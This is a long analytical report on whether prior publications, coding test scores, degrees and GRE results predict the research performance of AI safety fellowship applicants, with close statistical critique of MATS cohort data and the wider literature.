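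Researchers can also overcorrect if they assume too much restriction. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.20 among fellows, and its SD was 1.2 times as large among applicants. The corrected correlation is 0.24. A researcher who knew only that the program admitted 5% of applicants might assume a ratio of 2.7 and get 0.48. Sackett (2021) argues that personnel psychologists have substantially overcorrected in this way.

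Some researchers prefer the uncorrected figure. Carretta and Ree cite Damos, who argued that it is usually the best guide because airlines will never test a completely unselected population of would-be pilots. They reply that the relevant population is the people who apply. They also cite Linn and colleagues, who reviewed more than 700 validity studies and recommended reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures. That seems sensible for fellowships too, as long as the correction uses the standard deviation of the program's own applicants.

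### Designs that avoid the problem

Admitting some low scorers is the surest way to find out how they would perform. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent 1,143 men to pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores and kept the scores out of their service records. Of these men, 265 graduated. In the bottom three grades of a nine-grade aptitude scale, 16 of 442 men graduated, compared with 113 of 199 in the top three. According to Wiberg and Sundström, the correlation between test scores and performance in training was 0.64 among all the men, but 0.18 among those who met the usual standard.

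AI safety fellowships can't train a thousand unselected people, but they could fill a few places by lottery. If a signal has a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all applicants, a program would need about 29 people drawn at random from them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A program that admitted only the top 5% on the signal would need about 175 people for the same chance. MATS could reach 29 in three cohorts by setting aside 10 of its roughly 120 places in each. Some mentors would then spend months with people they would otherwise have turned down. Limiting the lottery to applicants above a minimum standard would make it less informative.

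Following rejected applicants is cheaper. *Prospective survey of performance of medical students during preclinical years* followed 517 people who applied to one British medical school and were accepted there or at another. *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes* compared applicants McMaster University accepted with those it did not. MATS could look up the later publications and jobs of people it rejected, though it would have no mentor evaluations for them.

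Comparing fellows with rejected applicants can mislead because a fellowship is supposed to improve people's prospects. If MATS helps its fellows publish, they will publish more than rejected applicants even if it chose them by lottery, and any signal it used for admission will appear to predict publication. In an extreme case of this problem, Yale's group knew of only about three rejected applicants who had ever become involved, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship.

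Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff can separate the fellowship's effect from the score's predictive power. These applicants are nearly identical, so a jump in later publications at the cutoff shows what the fellowship added. The score's predictive power shows in how steeply publications rise with it on each side of the cutoff. This works only if the program sticks to its cutoff. In MATS cohort 10.0, the nearest equivalent is the line in each stream's ranking between those who received offers and the 63 people on the waitlist. At most a few people are near each line, so MATS would have to combine many streams and several cohorts.

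## Do prior publications predict later research output?

People who have already published are more likely to publish again. But most early-career applicants have only a few papers, and a record that short is a weak guide to their later work. MATS rates publication records more highly, and describes reviewers' scores for them as its clearest "keep this signal" finding, partly because a set of models seems to predict which fellows will publish.

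### The MATS models

MATS used logistic regression, which estimates a probability from several facts about a person, to predict which fellows would have at least one tracked publication after the program. For cohorts 6.0 and 7.0, the inputs were a fellow's CodeSignal score, their level of education, and three separate counts of the items in their background classed as familiar, applied and expert. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, MATS added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and AI safety motivation, for a total of nine inputs.

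| Cohort | Fellows | Published | Inputs | AUC (95% interval) | Likely AUC if all inputs were useless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 5 | 0.72 (0.54–0.88) | about 0.7 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 5 | 0.76 (0.54–0.94) | about 0.75 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 0.78 (0.56–0.97) | 0.8–0.9 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 9 | 0.75 (0.59–0.88) | about 0.75 |

Random numbers would probably have produced AUCs about this high, judging by the last column, which is an approximation and not a MATS figure.

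A model with random inputs can get an AUC well above 0.5 because of overfitting. Logistic regression fits its weights to the people in the data, including coincidences among them, and MATS then tested each model on those same people. The problem is most extreme in cohort 8.0, which had 21 fellows. If we gave each fellow nine random numbers and flipped coins to decide who had published, some weighting of the numbers would separate the two groups perfectly about 41% of the time. That model would have an AUC of 1, but its weights would do no better than guessing on a new cohort.

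Cohort 9.0 has more fellows, but only 13 of them had published. That is fewer than two per input, and a common rule of thumb is at least ten. The AUCs should be compared with the last column, not with 0.5, so it isn't reassuring that the confidence intervals all lie above 0.5. The figures in that column depend on how MATS entered the background items, and would be about 0.03 to 0.06 lower if it combined the three counts into one input.

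MATS acknowledges that the AUCs would probably be lower for fellows the models hadn't seen, but still treats them as evidence of moderate signal. They are better read as no evidence either way, since a modest real relation could easily go unnoticed in groups this small.

The publication-record score made the largest contribution in both cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. If all nine inputs were useless, the same one would still come first in both cohorts one time in nine. The finding is plausible, but it may partly reflect papers that fellows had nearly finished before they arrived, especially in cohort 9.0, which had had little time to publish. MATS also says that this score consistently predicts mentor evaluations, but in its own analysis of those evaluations, it reports no consistently strong predictor and singles out research independence as the promising score.

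MATS could test this question better with the data it already has. The models for cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 appear to leave out everyone who stayed for the extension, probably because MATS files fellows under their latest cohort number. Including those 154 people would nearly triple the sample for these cohorts. MATS could also fit a model to cohort 8.0 and test it on 9.0, or check how well the publication-record score predicts publication by itself, with no weights to fit.

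Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied graduates of combined medical and research degrees. They fitted models to 70% of 4,659 survey respondents and tested the models on the other 30%. Information from applications did not predict whether graduates would end up in a research-oriented workplace. In a more detailed data set from two programs, adding publications during the PhD to the models did not improve the predictions.

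### Early papers and later papers

The closest parallel to a fellowship like MATS comes from medicine. *Can a Resident's Publication Record Predict Fellowship Publications?* (Prasad, Rho et al., 2014) followed 307 American doctors who were about to start fellowships in specialties such as cardiology. It counted each doctor's papers around when they applied and checked whether they published anything three to seven years later. The paper count predicted later publication with an AUC of 0.59. Overfitting can't have inflated this figure, because the count was the only predictor and there were no weights to fit.

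Of the 131 doctors with no papers, 34% published later. The share was somewhat higher, at 43–46%, among those with one to four papers, and barely varied with the number. It was 63% among the 24 with five or more. A program that required at least one paper would have turned away 44 of the 126 doctors who later published.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that programs shouldn't use publications to select fellows. This may be too strong for AI safety, because many doctors stop publishing to treat patients, even if they are good at research. Prasad and colleagues also cite a study of urologists that found a rank correlation of 0.5 between publications during and after residency.

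Among people who stay in research, the relation is somewhat clearer. *Predicting Publication Success for Biologists* (Laurance, Useche and colleagues, 2013) examined 182 biologists and environmental scientists with academic posts on four continents. The number of papers they had published by the end of their PhD explained 8.4% of the variation in how many they published over the next ten years, a correlation of about 0.3. At that correlation, a student in the top half for early papers has about a 59% chance of being in the top half later.

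A longer record predicted output much better. When Laurance and colleagues also counted papers from the first three years after the PhD, the total explained 29% of the variation in output over the following seven years. Many MATS applicants haven't started a PhD, so their records probably predict later output even less well than the records that explained 8.4% of the variation.

Laurance and colleagues say that counting early papers is an effective way to find rising stars, which seems too strong a claim for these results. They note that their findings apply only to people who stayed in academia. Bruna (2014), in *On identifying rising stars in ecology*, objects that they didn't account for country, type of institution or the share of time each person had for research. For example, if students and professors both publish more in some countries than in others, early and late output will correlate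 across the whole sample even if early papers don't predict which of two students in the same country will publish more later.

Early success looks more decisive in Marek Kwiek's much larger study of about 320,000 scientists, each of whom had published for at least 25 years. Being a top performer early in a career was the most important predictor of being one late. But the study leaves out scientists who stopped publishing sooner, and predicting 25 years of output is very different from predicting the next paper or two. In Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'*, Kwiek warns against using the results to push people out of research because of a weak early record.

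### Why forecasts of citations look so accurate

Some studies report far better predictions than these, usually of the h-index, which is the largest number n for which a researcher has n papers with at least n citations each. In *Predicting scientific success*, Acuna, Allesina and Kording (2012) used data on 3,293 scientists, nearly all of them neuroscientists, to build a formula that forecasts a scientist's h-index from their current h-index, number of papers, years since first paper, number of different journals and number of papers in prestigious journals. Northwestern University claimed in *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) that the formula was more than twice as accurate as the h-index alone. It was meant for people 5 to 15 years after their first paper, so most fellowship applicants would be too junior for it.

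Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, applied the same model to 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians. When all career stages were combined, its h-index forecasts for prominent physicists and biologists had an R² of about 0.75 even 15 years ahead. But they argue that most of this apparent accuracy arises because an h-index can never fall, so a forecast of someone's h-index in five years includes the h-index they already have.

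To see how much this matters, suppose that everyone's h-index grows each year by a random amount, so that nobody's future gains are predictable at all. The correlation between the h-index t years into a career and the h-index d years later is then

correlation = √(t / (t + d))

If yearly gains in h-index were random, a researcher's h-index five years into a career would still "predict" their h-index five years later with an R² of 5/10, or 0.5. Fifteen years in, the R² would be 15/20, or 0.75. Penner and colleagues confirmed this with artificial careers built from randomly drawn yearly gains, for which the R² was even higher than for the real careers.

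When they predicted the gain in h-index instead of its total, accuracy fell sharply, and it was much lower for assistant professors and other younger researchers than for prominent ones. Predictions from a CV with just one year of publishing were particularly poor. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, calls the reliability of such forecasts for early-career researchers "nearly nonexistent". The same problem affects newer models that predict total h-index. *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (Dong, Johnson and Chawla, 2016) reports an R² of 0.92 five years ahead for one such model.

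A fellowship wants to know about the papers an applicant hasn't written yet. *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact* (Mazloumian, 2012) examined citations to existing and future papers separately, using data on the careers of about 150,000 scientists. Past citations explained 80% of the variation in the next year's citations to existing papers, but very little of the variation in citations to future papers. Penner and colleagues found some correlation between the impact of a scientist's past and future papers, but it was low, and lower still for young researchers.

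### Ability and luck

Even if scientists differ in ability, their early papers are a poor guide to their later work. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation based on 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. Someone who has written 2 of an eventual 40 papers therefore has only a 5% chance of having already written their most-cited one.

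Sinatra and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, drawn afresh for every paper, and Q is a factor specific to the scientist that stays roughly constant. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce.

We can use their estimates to calculate how well citations to a few papers indicate the author's Q. On a logarithmic scale, luck has a variance of 0.93 and Q has a variance of 0.21, so Q accounts for 0.21/1.14, or 18%, of the variation in citations between papers. Citations to one paper would have a correlation of 0.43 with its author's Q, but only 0.18 with citations to that author's next paper. Averaging over more papers cancels out some of the luck, raising the correlation with Q to 0.64 with three papers and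 0.83 with ten. These figures assume that each paper has had ten years to accumulate citations, and no fellowship can wait that long to assess applicants.

The number of papers is also informative, but only weakly. The estimates imply a correlation of about 0.34 between Q and the total number of papers a physicist writes.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that creative careers outside physics show the same random timing and fit the Q model well. However, *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the model so that a person's level can rise temporarily, in which case a run of excellent papers might not last.

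It is also unclear whether Q measures talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a modified version of a model in which scientists cite papers at random and copy references from them could produce the same patterns. Sinatra and colleagues say Q may depend on education, institution or the size of a research community. Their main sample also leaves out people who quit early, the people an admissions process would most like to identify in advance.

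### What does a paper show?

A first paper is evidence that the applicant can help finish a project, but it also reflects the supervisor, who may have chosen the question, found the computing power and rewritten the draft. Two equally able applicants could have very different publication records if only one had this help. If both then join a program that gives everyone a mentor, much of the difference in their output might disappear.

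Research on computer science careers shows that connections matter, at least for getting jobs. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) tested predictions of where US computer science faculty would be hired. A model that used the rank of their PhD department and their number of first-author papers predicted better when data on their co-authors was added. The improvement was greatest for jobs at the ten highest-ranked departments.

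Papers can create success as well as predict it. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. They found that publication itself improved authors' career chances. Getting a job is therefore a misleading test of whether publications reveal ability. The Scientist's *Can Publication Records Predict Future PIs?* describes a model that used publication data to predict who would lead a research group, with an AUC of 0.83. That is much higher than the 0.59 for predicting doctors' later papers, but the committees that hire group leaders also read publication lists.

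There is some evidence that past work predicts the quality of new work in machine learning. *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict reviewers' ratings and acceptance at top AI conferences from only a research idea and information about its authors. Including the authors' past output made the predictions more accurate. But the study looked at whole teams, and a senior co-author's record may well account for most of the improvement.

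A strong record in one area may also transfer badly to another. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists who were active before 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet set off the shift to deep learning. They argue that persistence, normally a virtue in science, can become a disadvantage during such a shift. Many applicants to AI safety programs are changing fields, so their papers may show that they can do research, but not that they will choose good questions in a new area.

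### Applicants who have had no chance to publish

A lack of publications is weak evidence against an applicant who has not had the time or opportunity to publish. A fourth-year PhD student without a paper has probably struggled, but an undergraduate at a university with no machine-learning group, or an engineer at a company that keeps its work secret, may never have had a suitable project. Even among the 182 established academics in the study by Laurance and colleagues, 26 had published nothing by the year they finished their PhD.

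Programs can partly allow for this by comparing applicants who have had similar opportunities. One first-author paper after a year of part-time research is more impressive than three after five years in a large lab. Laurance and colleagues recommend counting papers at a fixed career stage for much the same reason, and Bruna's point about research time applies to applicants as well as professors. Programs need a different signal for applicants who have had no opportunity to publish, because giving them a low score for having no papers would penalize them for something unrelated to their ability.

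### Will AI-assisted papers weaken the signal?

A paper is evidence that an applicant is strong because strong researchers are more likely than weak ones to have written one. AI tools that make papers easier to write could narrow this gap. Suppose a quarter of applicants are strong, and 60% of strong applicants have a paper, compared with 20% of the rest. Half of the applicants with papers are then strong. If AI tools raise those rates to 80% and 60%, only 31% of the applicants with papers are strong.

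AI tools could instead widen the gap if strong researchers get more out of them, and using AI well is now part of doing research well. Acceptance at a selective conference may also remain informative after simply having a paper no longer is, unless a surge in submissions makes reviewers' decisions more random. There is little direct evidence on these questions, and most of the studies above cover careers that began long before AI could draft a paper.

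Publication measures have lost value before, though. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* compared rankings of scientists by h-index with rankings by the awards they held five years later. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.32 in 2004 to 0.24 in 2014. For a version of the index that divides the credit for each paper among its authors, it fell only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33. This suggests that the h-index declined because it counts papers without accounting for how much each author contributed, and AI assistance makes those contributions harder to judge. MATS bans the use of LLMs in applications, but that doesn't help its reviewers judge how much of an applicant's earlier papers an LLM wrote.

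## Do coding tests predict research performance?

At MATS, fellows who scored higher on a coding test did not get better evaluations from their mentors, even though much AI safety research involves running experiments on AI models.

MATS used the same timed programming test, CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment, in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. Between 57% and 71% of people who completed an application had a score. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these scores with both admission and mentor evaluations.

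| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and an evaluation | Correlation with evaluation (ρ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

When the three cohorts are pooled, the correlation between coding test scores and evaluations is about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. Even a correlation of +0.2 among fellows therefore looks unlikely.

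The pattern MATS calls the CodeSignal paradox isn't very paradoxical, because MATS used the score in selecting these cohorts. The AUCs may also be slightly too high, because MATS recorded a score of 0 for applicants it judged to have cheated, and it presumably admitted few of them.

MATS recommends that it "drop or de-emphasize CodeSignal in selection". The evidence supports giving no extra credit for a very high score, but it doesn't show that MATS can safely ignore a very low one.

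### Strong coders and mission alignment

Averaging mentors' four ratings could hide a relation between coding scores and research execution, but the separate correlations rule out a strong one.

| Mentors' rating | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | Pooled (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.03 (−0.17 to +0.11) |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 (−0.21 to +0.07) |
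| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | +0.05 | −0.15 (−0.29 to −0.01) |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 (−0.38 to −0.11) |

MATS describes these correlations as small and inconsistent, which is fair for the first three rows. But fellows with higher coding scores had lower ratings for mission alignment in every cohort.

Collider bias could explain this, since MATS might admit a brilliant programmer with only a moderate interest in AI safety but require obvious commitment from a mediocre one. If coding scores and motivation were unrelated among applicants, and each had a correlation of 0.4 with the overall judgment that decides admission, admitting the top 12% would produce a correlation of about −0.15 between the two among fellows. A correlation of 0.4 is about what the AUCs imply for coding scores in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0.

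Motivation would need to correlate at nearly 0.6 with the admission judgment to produce the full −0.25. Alternatively, strong coders may be somewhat less motivated even among applicants. For example, some experienced software engineers might apply mainly because they want a job at an AI company.

Reviewers scored applicants' AI safety motivation in MATS cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, so MATS could check how those scores relate to coding scores. If the two are unrelated among applicants but negatively related among fellows, selection probably caused the negative relationship, and MATS would have no reason to suspect strong coders of lacking commitment.

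### Ranking fellows and screening out weak applicants

A program can use a coding test to rank applicants or only to reject those who score below a minimum. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to pre-screen more applicants for software engineering ability, which suggests it had a minimum in mind then.

The correlations among fellows are good evidence against using the test to rank people. MATS reports no correction for range restriction, but correcting for it would hardly change the result if scores follow a bell curve. In that case, the AUCs imply that the standard deviation of scores among people admitted was still about 87–94% of that among all test takers.

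Selection on other qualities probably had a larger effect. If the judgment that decided admission had a correlation of 0.4 with later evaluations, the pooled correlation of −0.09 among fellows would correspond to about +0.06 among everyone who took the test, with an interval of roughly −0.06 to +0.18. So the test might be slightly useful for ranking applicants, but is unlikely to be very useful. MATS also finds that CodeSignal's contribution remains small or negative in regressions that include other application features, though each regression covers fewer than 70 fellows.

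These calculations assume that research performance changes linearly with the test score. A minimum score makes sense if performance instead levels off above some point. A fellow who can't get an experiment to run will struggle, but coding twice as fast as a competent colleague may help little, because choosing the experiment and interpreting its results take most of the effort.

For example, suppose the bottom fifth of test takers would perform one standard deviation worse than everyone else, and that the score makes no difference above that level. The correlation between scores and performance would be about 0.26 among all test takers. But judging by the AUCs, only about 4% of the fellows with evaluations came from the bottom fifth, so the correlation among fellows would be only about 0.07. That is just above the pooled interval, and selection on other qualities would lower it further.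 MATS could therefore have seen much the same results even if a minimum score were very useful.

Looking at the low scorers wouldn't settle the question either. By the same estimate, only about nine of the 198 fellows with both a score and an evaluation came from the bottom fifth. Comparing them with the other fellows would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap were at least about one standard deviation. Those nine also got in despite their scores, presumably because something else about them was impressive, so their results are a poor guide to how a typical low scorer would do.

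MATS says that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that finely ranking the top applicants is largely guesswork. This is a reason to test a low minimum score before abandoning coding scores, by admitting a few low scorers with otherwise good applications in each cohort.

However, the test also has to be worth the time it takes. yeedrag reported spending about two hours on it. At that rate, the 924 people with scores in cohort 9.0 spent more than 1,800 hours on the test. If reviewers can tell from applicants' past projects who can't program, a minimum score adds nothing. Dropping the test might be sensible for that reason, even though the correlations don't show that it fails as a screen.

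### Applicants advanced for their scores

In cohort 10.0, MATS advanced 14 applicants to stream review because their CodeSignal scores were in the top 10%. They took a custom version of the test, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from earlier cohorts. Streams ranked five of the 14. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares all 14 high scorers with the 14 applicants with the lowest application composites among those who advanced in the regular way. Streams ranked none of the latter group, and MATS concludes that advancing the high scorers "added clear value".

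The comparison flatters the high scorers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the composites of the 14 regular applicants averaged 0.06. People with almost no score on the empirical rubric may well have reached Stage 3 through another track, and it would be surprising if many streams had wanted them for empirical research. In the bottom fifth of empirical applicants by composite, streams ranked fewer than 1%, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*

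The composites of the 14 high scorers averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for all empirical applicants at Stage 3. It is unclear why they needed a special route, and as a group they provide little evidence that a high coding score can make up for a weak composite. Streams ranked 19% of all empirical applicants at Stage 3. If each of the 14 had that same chance, five or more of them would make a ranked list about one time in ten.

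The larger sample from the same cohort suggests that coding tests are modestly predictive. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that, among 676 empirical applicants at Stage 3, CodeSignal scores predicted being on a ranked list with an AUC of 0.61. Adding the scores to the composite raised its AUC only from 0.677 to 0.688, and the interval for the improvement runs from −0.020 to +0.039. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found only a weak correlation (+0.15, with an interval that includes zero) between CodeSignal scores and results on a five-hour take-home test.

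More importantly, a place on a ranked list shows that a stream wanted someone, not that they did good research. In the three earlier cohorts, CodeSignal scores predicted admission better than in cohort 10.0 but still didn't predict mentor evaluations. The five high scorers show that some streams wanted people the regular process would have rejected. Once mentors have evaluated the cohort, it will be clearer whether those streams chose well, but five people are too few to settle the question.

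### What does a coding score mean when AI writes the code?

AI coding tools improved a lot while MATS was collecting these scores. Applications for cohort 7.0 closed in October 2024, according to MATS's *Program Overview*, and the deadline for cohort 9.0 was October 2025. The correlation between the scores and mentor evaluations was no lower in cohort 9.0, but the samples are too small to reveal a moderate change.

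A coding test can quickly lose its value as AI models improve. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test that Hume designed for Anthropic's performance engineering team, in which candidates speed up code for a simulated computer chip. More than 1,000 people have completed it, and candidates are allowed to use AI. By May 2025, over half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit, so Hume rewrote the test to start where that model began to struggle, and shortened it to two hours. Within months, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any human had achieved in two hours.

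Hume replaced the test with puzzles on which Opus 4.5 did worse, written in an unusual, tightly restricted programming language. He regrets that the new test is less like the job. A fellowship would face the same trade-off and have to keep replacing the test as models improve. Each replacement would make it harder to combine scores from several cohorts, which MATS needs to do to learn whether a test works.

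Banning AI from a coding test works only if applicants obey. In a 2025 survey of 63 interviewers by The Pragmatic Engineer, 81% of those at large technology companies said they had suspected candidates of using AI to cheat, and 31% had caught someone. MATS has had this problem with its test of research taste. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that applicants flagged for misusing AI scored high on that test, but streams rarely ranked them. Undetected cheating on CodeSignal would give some weak programmers high scores and make the test look less useful than it would be without cheating.

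Even when applicants don't cheat, their scores may now measure a less important skill. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code (Shibu, 2026, *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*). Standard coding tests don't measure how well people delegate work to AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision (Eadicicco, 2026, *AI is changing this job so fast*). If a fellow can get an agent to code an experiment in minutes, typing speed and memory for syntax matter much less than they did in 2024.

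However, understanding code might matter more, because an agent's mistake can produce a plausible but false research result that someone has to notice. Hume says his team's work now includes difficult debugging, designing systems, and working out how to verify that they are correct. A traditional coding test may still measure some of the understanding this work requires, so it's unclear whether AI makes the test more or less useful for choosing researchers.

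Google responded by planning a trial for the second half of 2026 in which candidates for some junior and mid-level jobs use its Gemini model to find bugs in existing code and improve it. Interviewers grade how well they prompt the model, check its output and debug. TechRadar's *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* describes a more drastic change by one manager, Felix Rieseberg, in October 2026. He now looks for good judgment in candidates' prototypes, but says he hasn't yet worked out how to interview people who build well with AI.

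Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for research, tests both basic coding and the ability to direct agents. In *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, it says that its engineers spend most of their day directing agents. Its longer technical interviews therefore test whether candidates can plan the work, set priorities, notice risks and review what agents produce. Many candidates start without a plan or approve long pieces of code that they can't have read. For some roles, Elicit still begins with simple coding problems that candidates solve without AI, to check that they are fluent in the programming language. It treats basic coding as a minimum requirement and relies on other evidence to distinguish between good candidates. MATS's data don't rule out using CodeSignal in the same way.

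These newer tests may suit AI safety fellowships better, but there is little evidence yet that they predict performance. Hume says his original test "proved predictive", citing a top scorer who worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several excellent engineers whom Anthropic hired straight from university. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they don't show how applicants who failed the test would have done. A fellowship could give applicants an agent-assisted test without using the scores in admissions, then compare the scores with mentors' evaluations of those who get in.

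## Do degrees, grades and university prestige predict research performance?

Grades and admissions tests predict how well students do in graduate courses, but they are weak predictors of how much research those students will produce. There is less evidence on degrees and university prestige, and it is harder to interpret because a degree may reflect ability, training or opportunity. Universities select their students, and some students never finish. Graduates may also have had years of practice in designing experiments, as well as access to good supervisors, computing power and time for research.

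These differences matter to a fellowship because an advantage that came from opportunity may fade after admission, as with early papers. Requiring a doctorate would also turn away engineers who learned the same skills at work.

### Degrees in AI safety programs

In MATS cohort 9.0, 35% of applicants were at bachelor's level, 36% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The doctoral share had risen from 20% in cohort 6.0.

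MATS included education level in its models of mentor evaluations for cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 and found that no input was a consistently strong predictor. No AI safety program appears to have published a direct comparison of how fellows with different degrees perform.

The MATS models could easily miss a real advantage. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, they also include reviewers' scores for research independence and publication record. If a doctorate helps mainly by teaching people to work independently, the models would attribute that benefit to the independence score. They also seem to treat education as a scale with equal steps, so the step from a bachelor's to a master's counts as much as the step from a master's to a doctorate, even though a doctorate usually involves far more research.

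Mentors' expectations could also hide an advantage, because a mentor may give an undergraduate and a postdoctoral researcher the same score for very different work if each did well for their career stage. MATS could reduce this problem by asking mentors to rate everyone against one fixed standard, such as what they would expect of a newly hired researcher.

### Half a century of GRE studies

Graduate schools have much more data. Studies of the GRE show how well academic ability in general predicts research performance, although MATS doesn't list the GRE among its signals. The GRE General Test has verbal and quantitative sections, and a writing test replaced its analytical section in 2002. Separate Subject Tests cover particular fields, such as physics or psychology.

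*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results from 1,753 samples totaling 82,659 graduate students. The table shows its estimated correlations.

| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject Test | Undergraduate grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate grades | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
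| Completing the degree | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Research output | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | no data |
| Citations | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | no data |

Quantitative test scores have a correlation of 0.47 with faculty ratings, so a student in the top half on the test has about a 66% chance of being in the top half for ratings. The correlation with research output is 0.11, so the same student has only about a 54% chance of being in the top half for output.

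The GRE figures are estimates for everyone who might apply, and they are considerably higher than the correlations among enrolled students. For example, the average observed correlation between quantitative scores and faculty ratings was 0.25. Correcting for range restriction raises it to about 0.33, and also correcting for the unreliability of faculty ratings raises it to 0.47. For the second correction, Kuncel and colleagues used a reliability of 0.52, which they took from studies of supervisors' ratings in ordinary jobs.

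They made no such allowance for research output or citations, so the table exaggerates the gap between research and the other outcomes. But the gap existed before any correction, when quantitative scores had an average correlation of 0.21 with graduate grades and 0.08 with research output.

The research figures are also old. All of the citation data and most of the data on research output came from Creager's 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships. Like today's fellowship applicants, they were ambitious and research-minded, but they worked in a very different scientific system.

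Subject Tests predicted most outcomes better than the General Test. Kuncel and colleagues expected this, because a student who already knows a field has a framework for learning more of it and can do better research from the start. The result suggests that prior learning matters as well as general ability. However, people who are more interested in a subject also tend to know more about it, so the Subject Tests may partly measure motivation.

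### Why are course grades easier to predict than research?

Exams and courses both reward people who can solve well-defined problems with known answers in a limited time. Researchers also have to decide which problem to work on and when to give up on an approach. *The Relation of Tests of Scientific Reasoning to Each Other* argues that tests like the GRE measure general cognitive ability reasonably well but not the research skills that matter most in science.

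Motivation probably matters more in research as well. Kuncel and colleagues describe performance as the product of knowing what to do, knowing how to do it and choosing to keep doing it. The GRE measures what people can do when they try hard for a few hours. Publishing a paper may take years of work and several rounds of rejection. Some graduate students also don't want a research career, so their lack of papers is not evidence about their ability.

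Students also take most of their courses in the first two years, while a mentor's final evaluation may come more than six years after the GRE. In the meantime, students change, and their supervisors and projects start to affect their performance.

Finally, a grade average is a more reliable measure than a count of papers. It combines many separate assessments, and its reliability was 0.80 to 0.84 in the studies that Kuncel and colleagues used. By contrast, a count of first-author papers cannot distinguish well between strong and weak researchers among the PhD graduates of one biomedical program at Vanderbilt University. They had published an average of only 1.8 such papers, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If all of them had been equally productive and papers had arrived at random, the standard deviation would have been about 1.3. The real spread was even narrower, perhaps because students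 tend to graduate once they have a paper or two.

### The null results from biomedicine

The Vanderbilt figures come from *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017), which studied 495 students who started between 2003 and 2011. Of those who graduated, 271 reported their publications. GRE scores, undergraduate grades, college selectivity and previous advanced degrees all failed to predict the number of first-author papers.

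The same information did predict coursework grades. With everything else held constant, students whose undergraduate grades were one standard deviation higher had first-semester grades 0.28 standard deviations higher. The figure was 0.16 each for the verbal and quantitative tests.

These results and the meta-analysis are compatible on research output. The significance level that Moneta-Koehler and colleagues report implies that the correlation between quantitative scores and number of papers was almost certainly between −0.15 and +0.15. The average of 0.08 in the older studies is well within that range. The two teams disagreed about whether the GRE is a valid predictor, but both found that its scores very weakly predict how many papers a student will write.

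The studies disagree more clearly about faculty ratings. At Vanderbilt, GRE quantitative scores showed no relation to mentors' overall assessments of 210 graduates (0.00, with an interval of about −0.17 to +0.17). All the admissions information together explained about 1% of the variation in those assessments, compared with 15% of the variation in ratings of how well students had handled their classes. Mentors rated only students who had finished, which excludes many of the weakest, and the program's students had GRE scores about 100 points above the national average on each section.

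The Vanderbilt study also contains rare evidence on degrees. Mentors rated students who arrived with a master's, medical or pharmacy degree about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations worse on technical ability and leadership. This is weak evidence that extra training is useless, let alone harmful. Only about 5% of students had such a degree, which is probably around ten people. The researchers also estimated 90 relationships between admissions information and ratings. Twelve looked significant, and four or five would be expected to by chance. Even if the difference is real, mentors may have expected more of these students.

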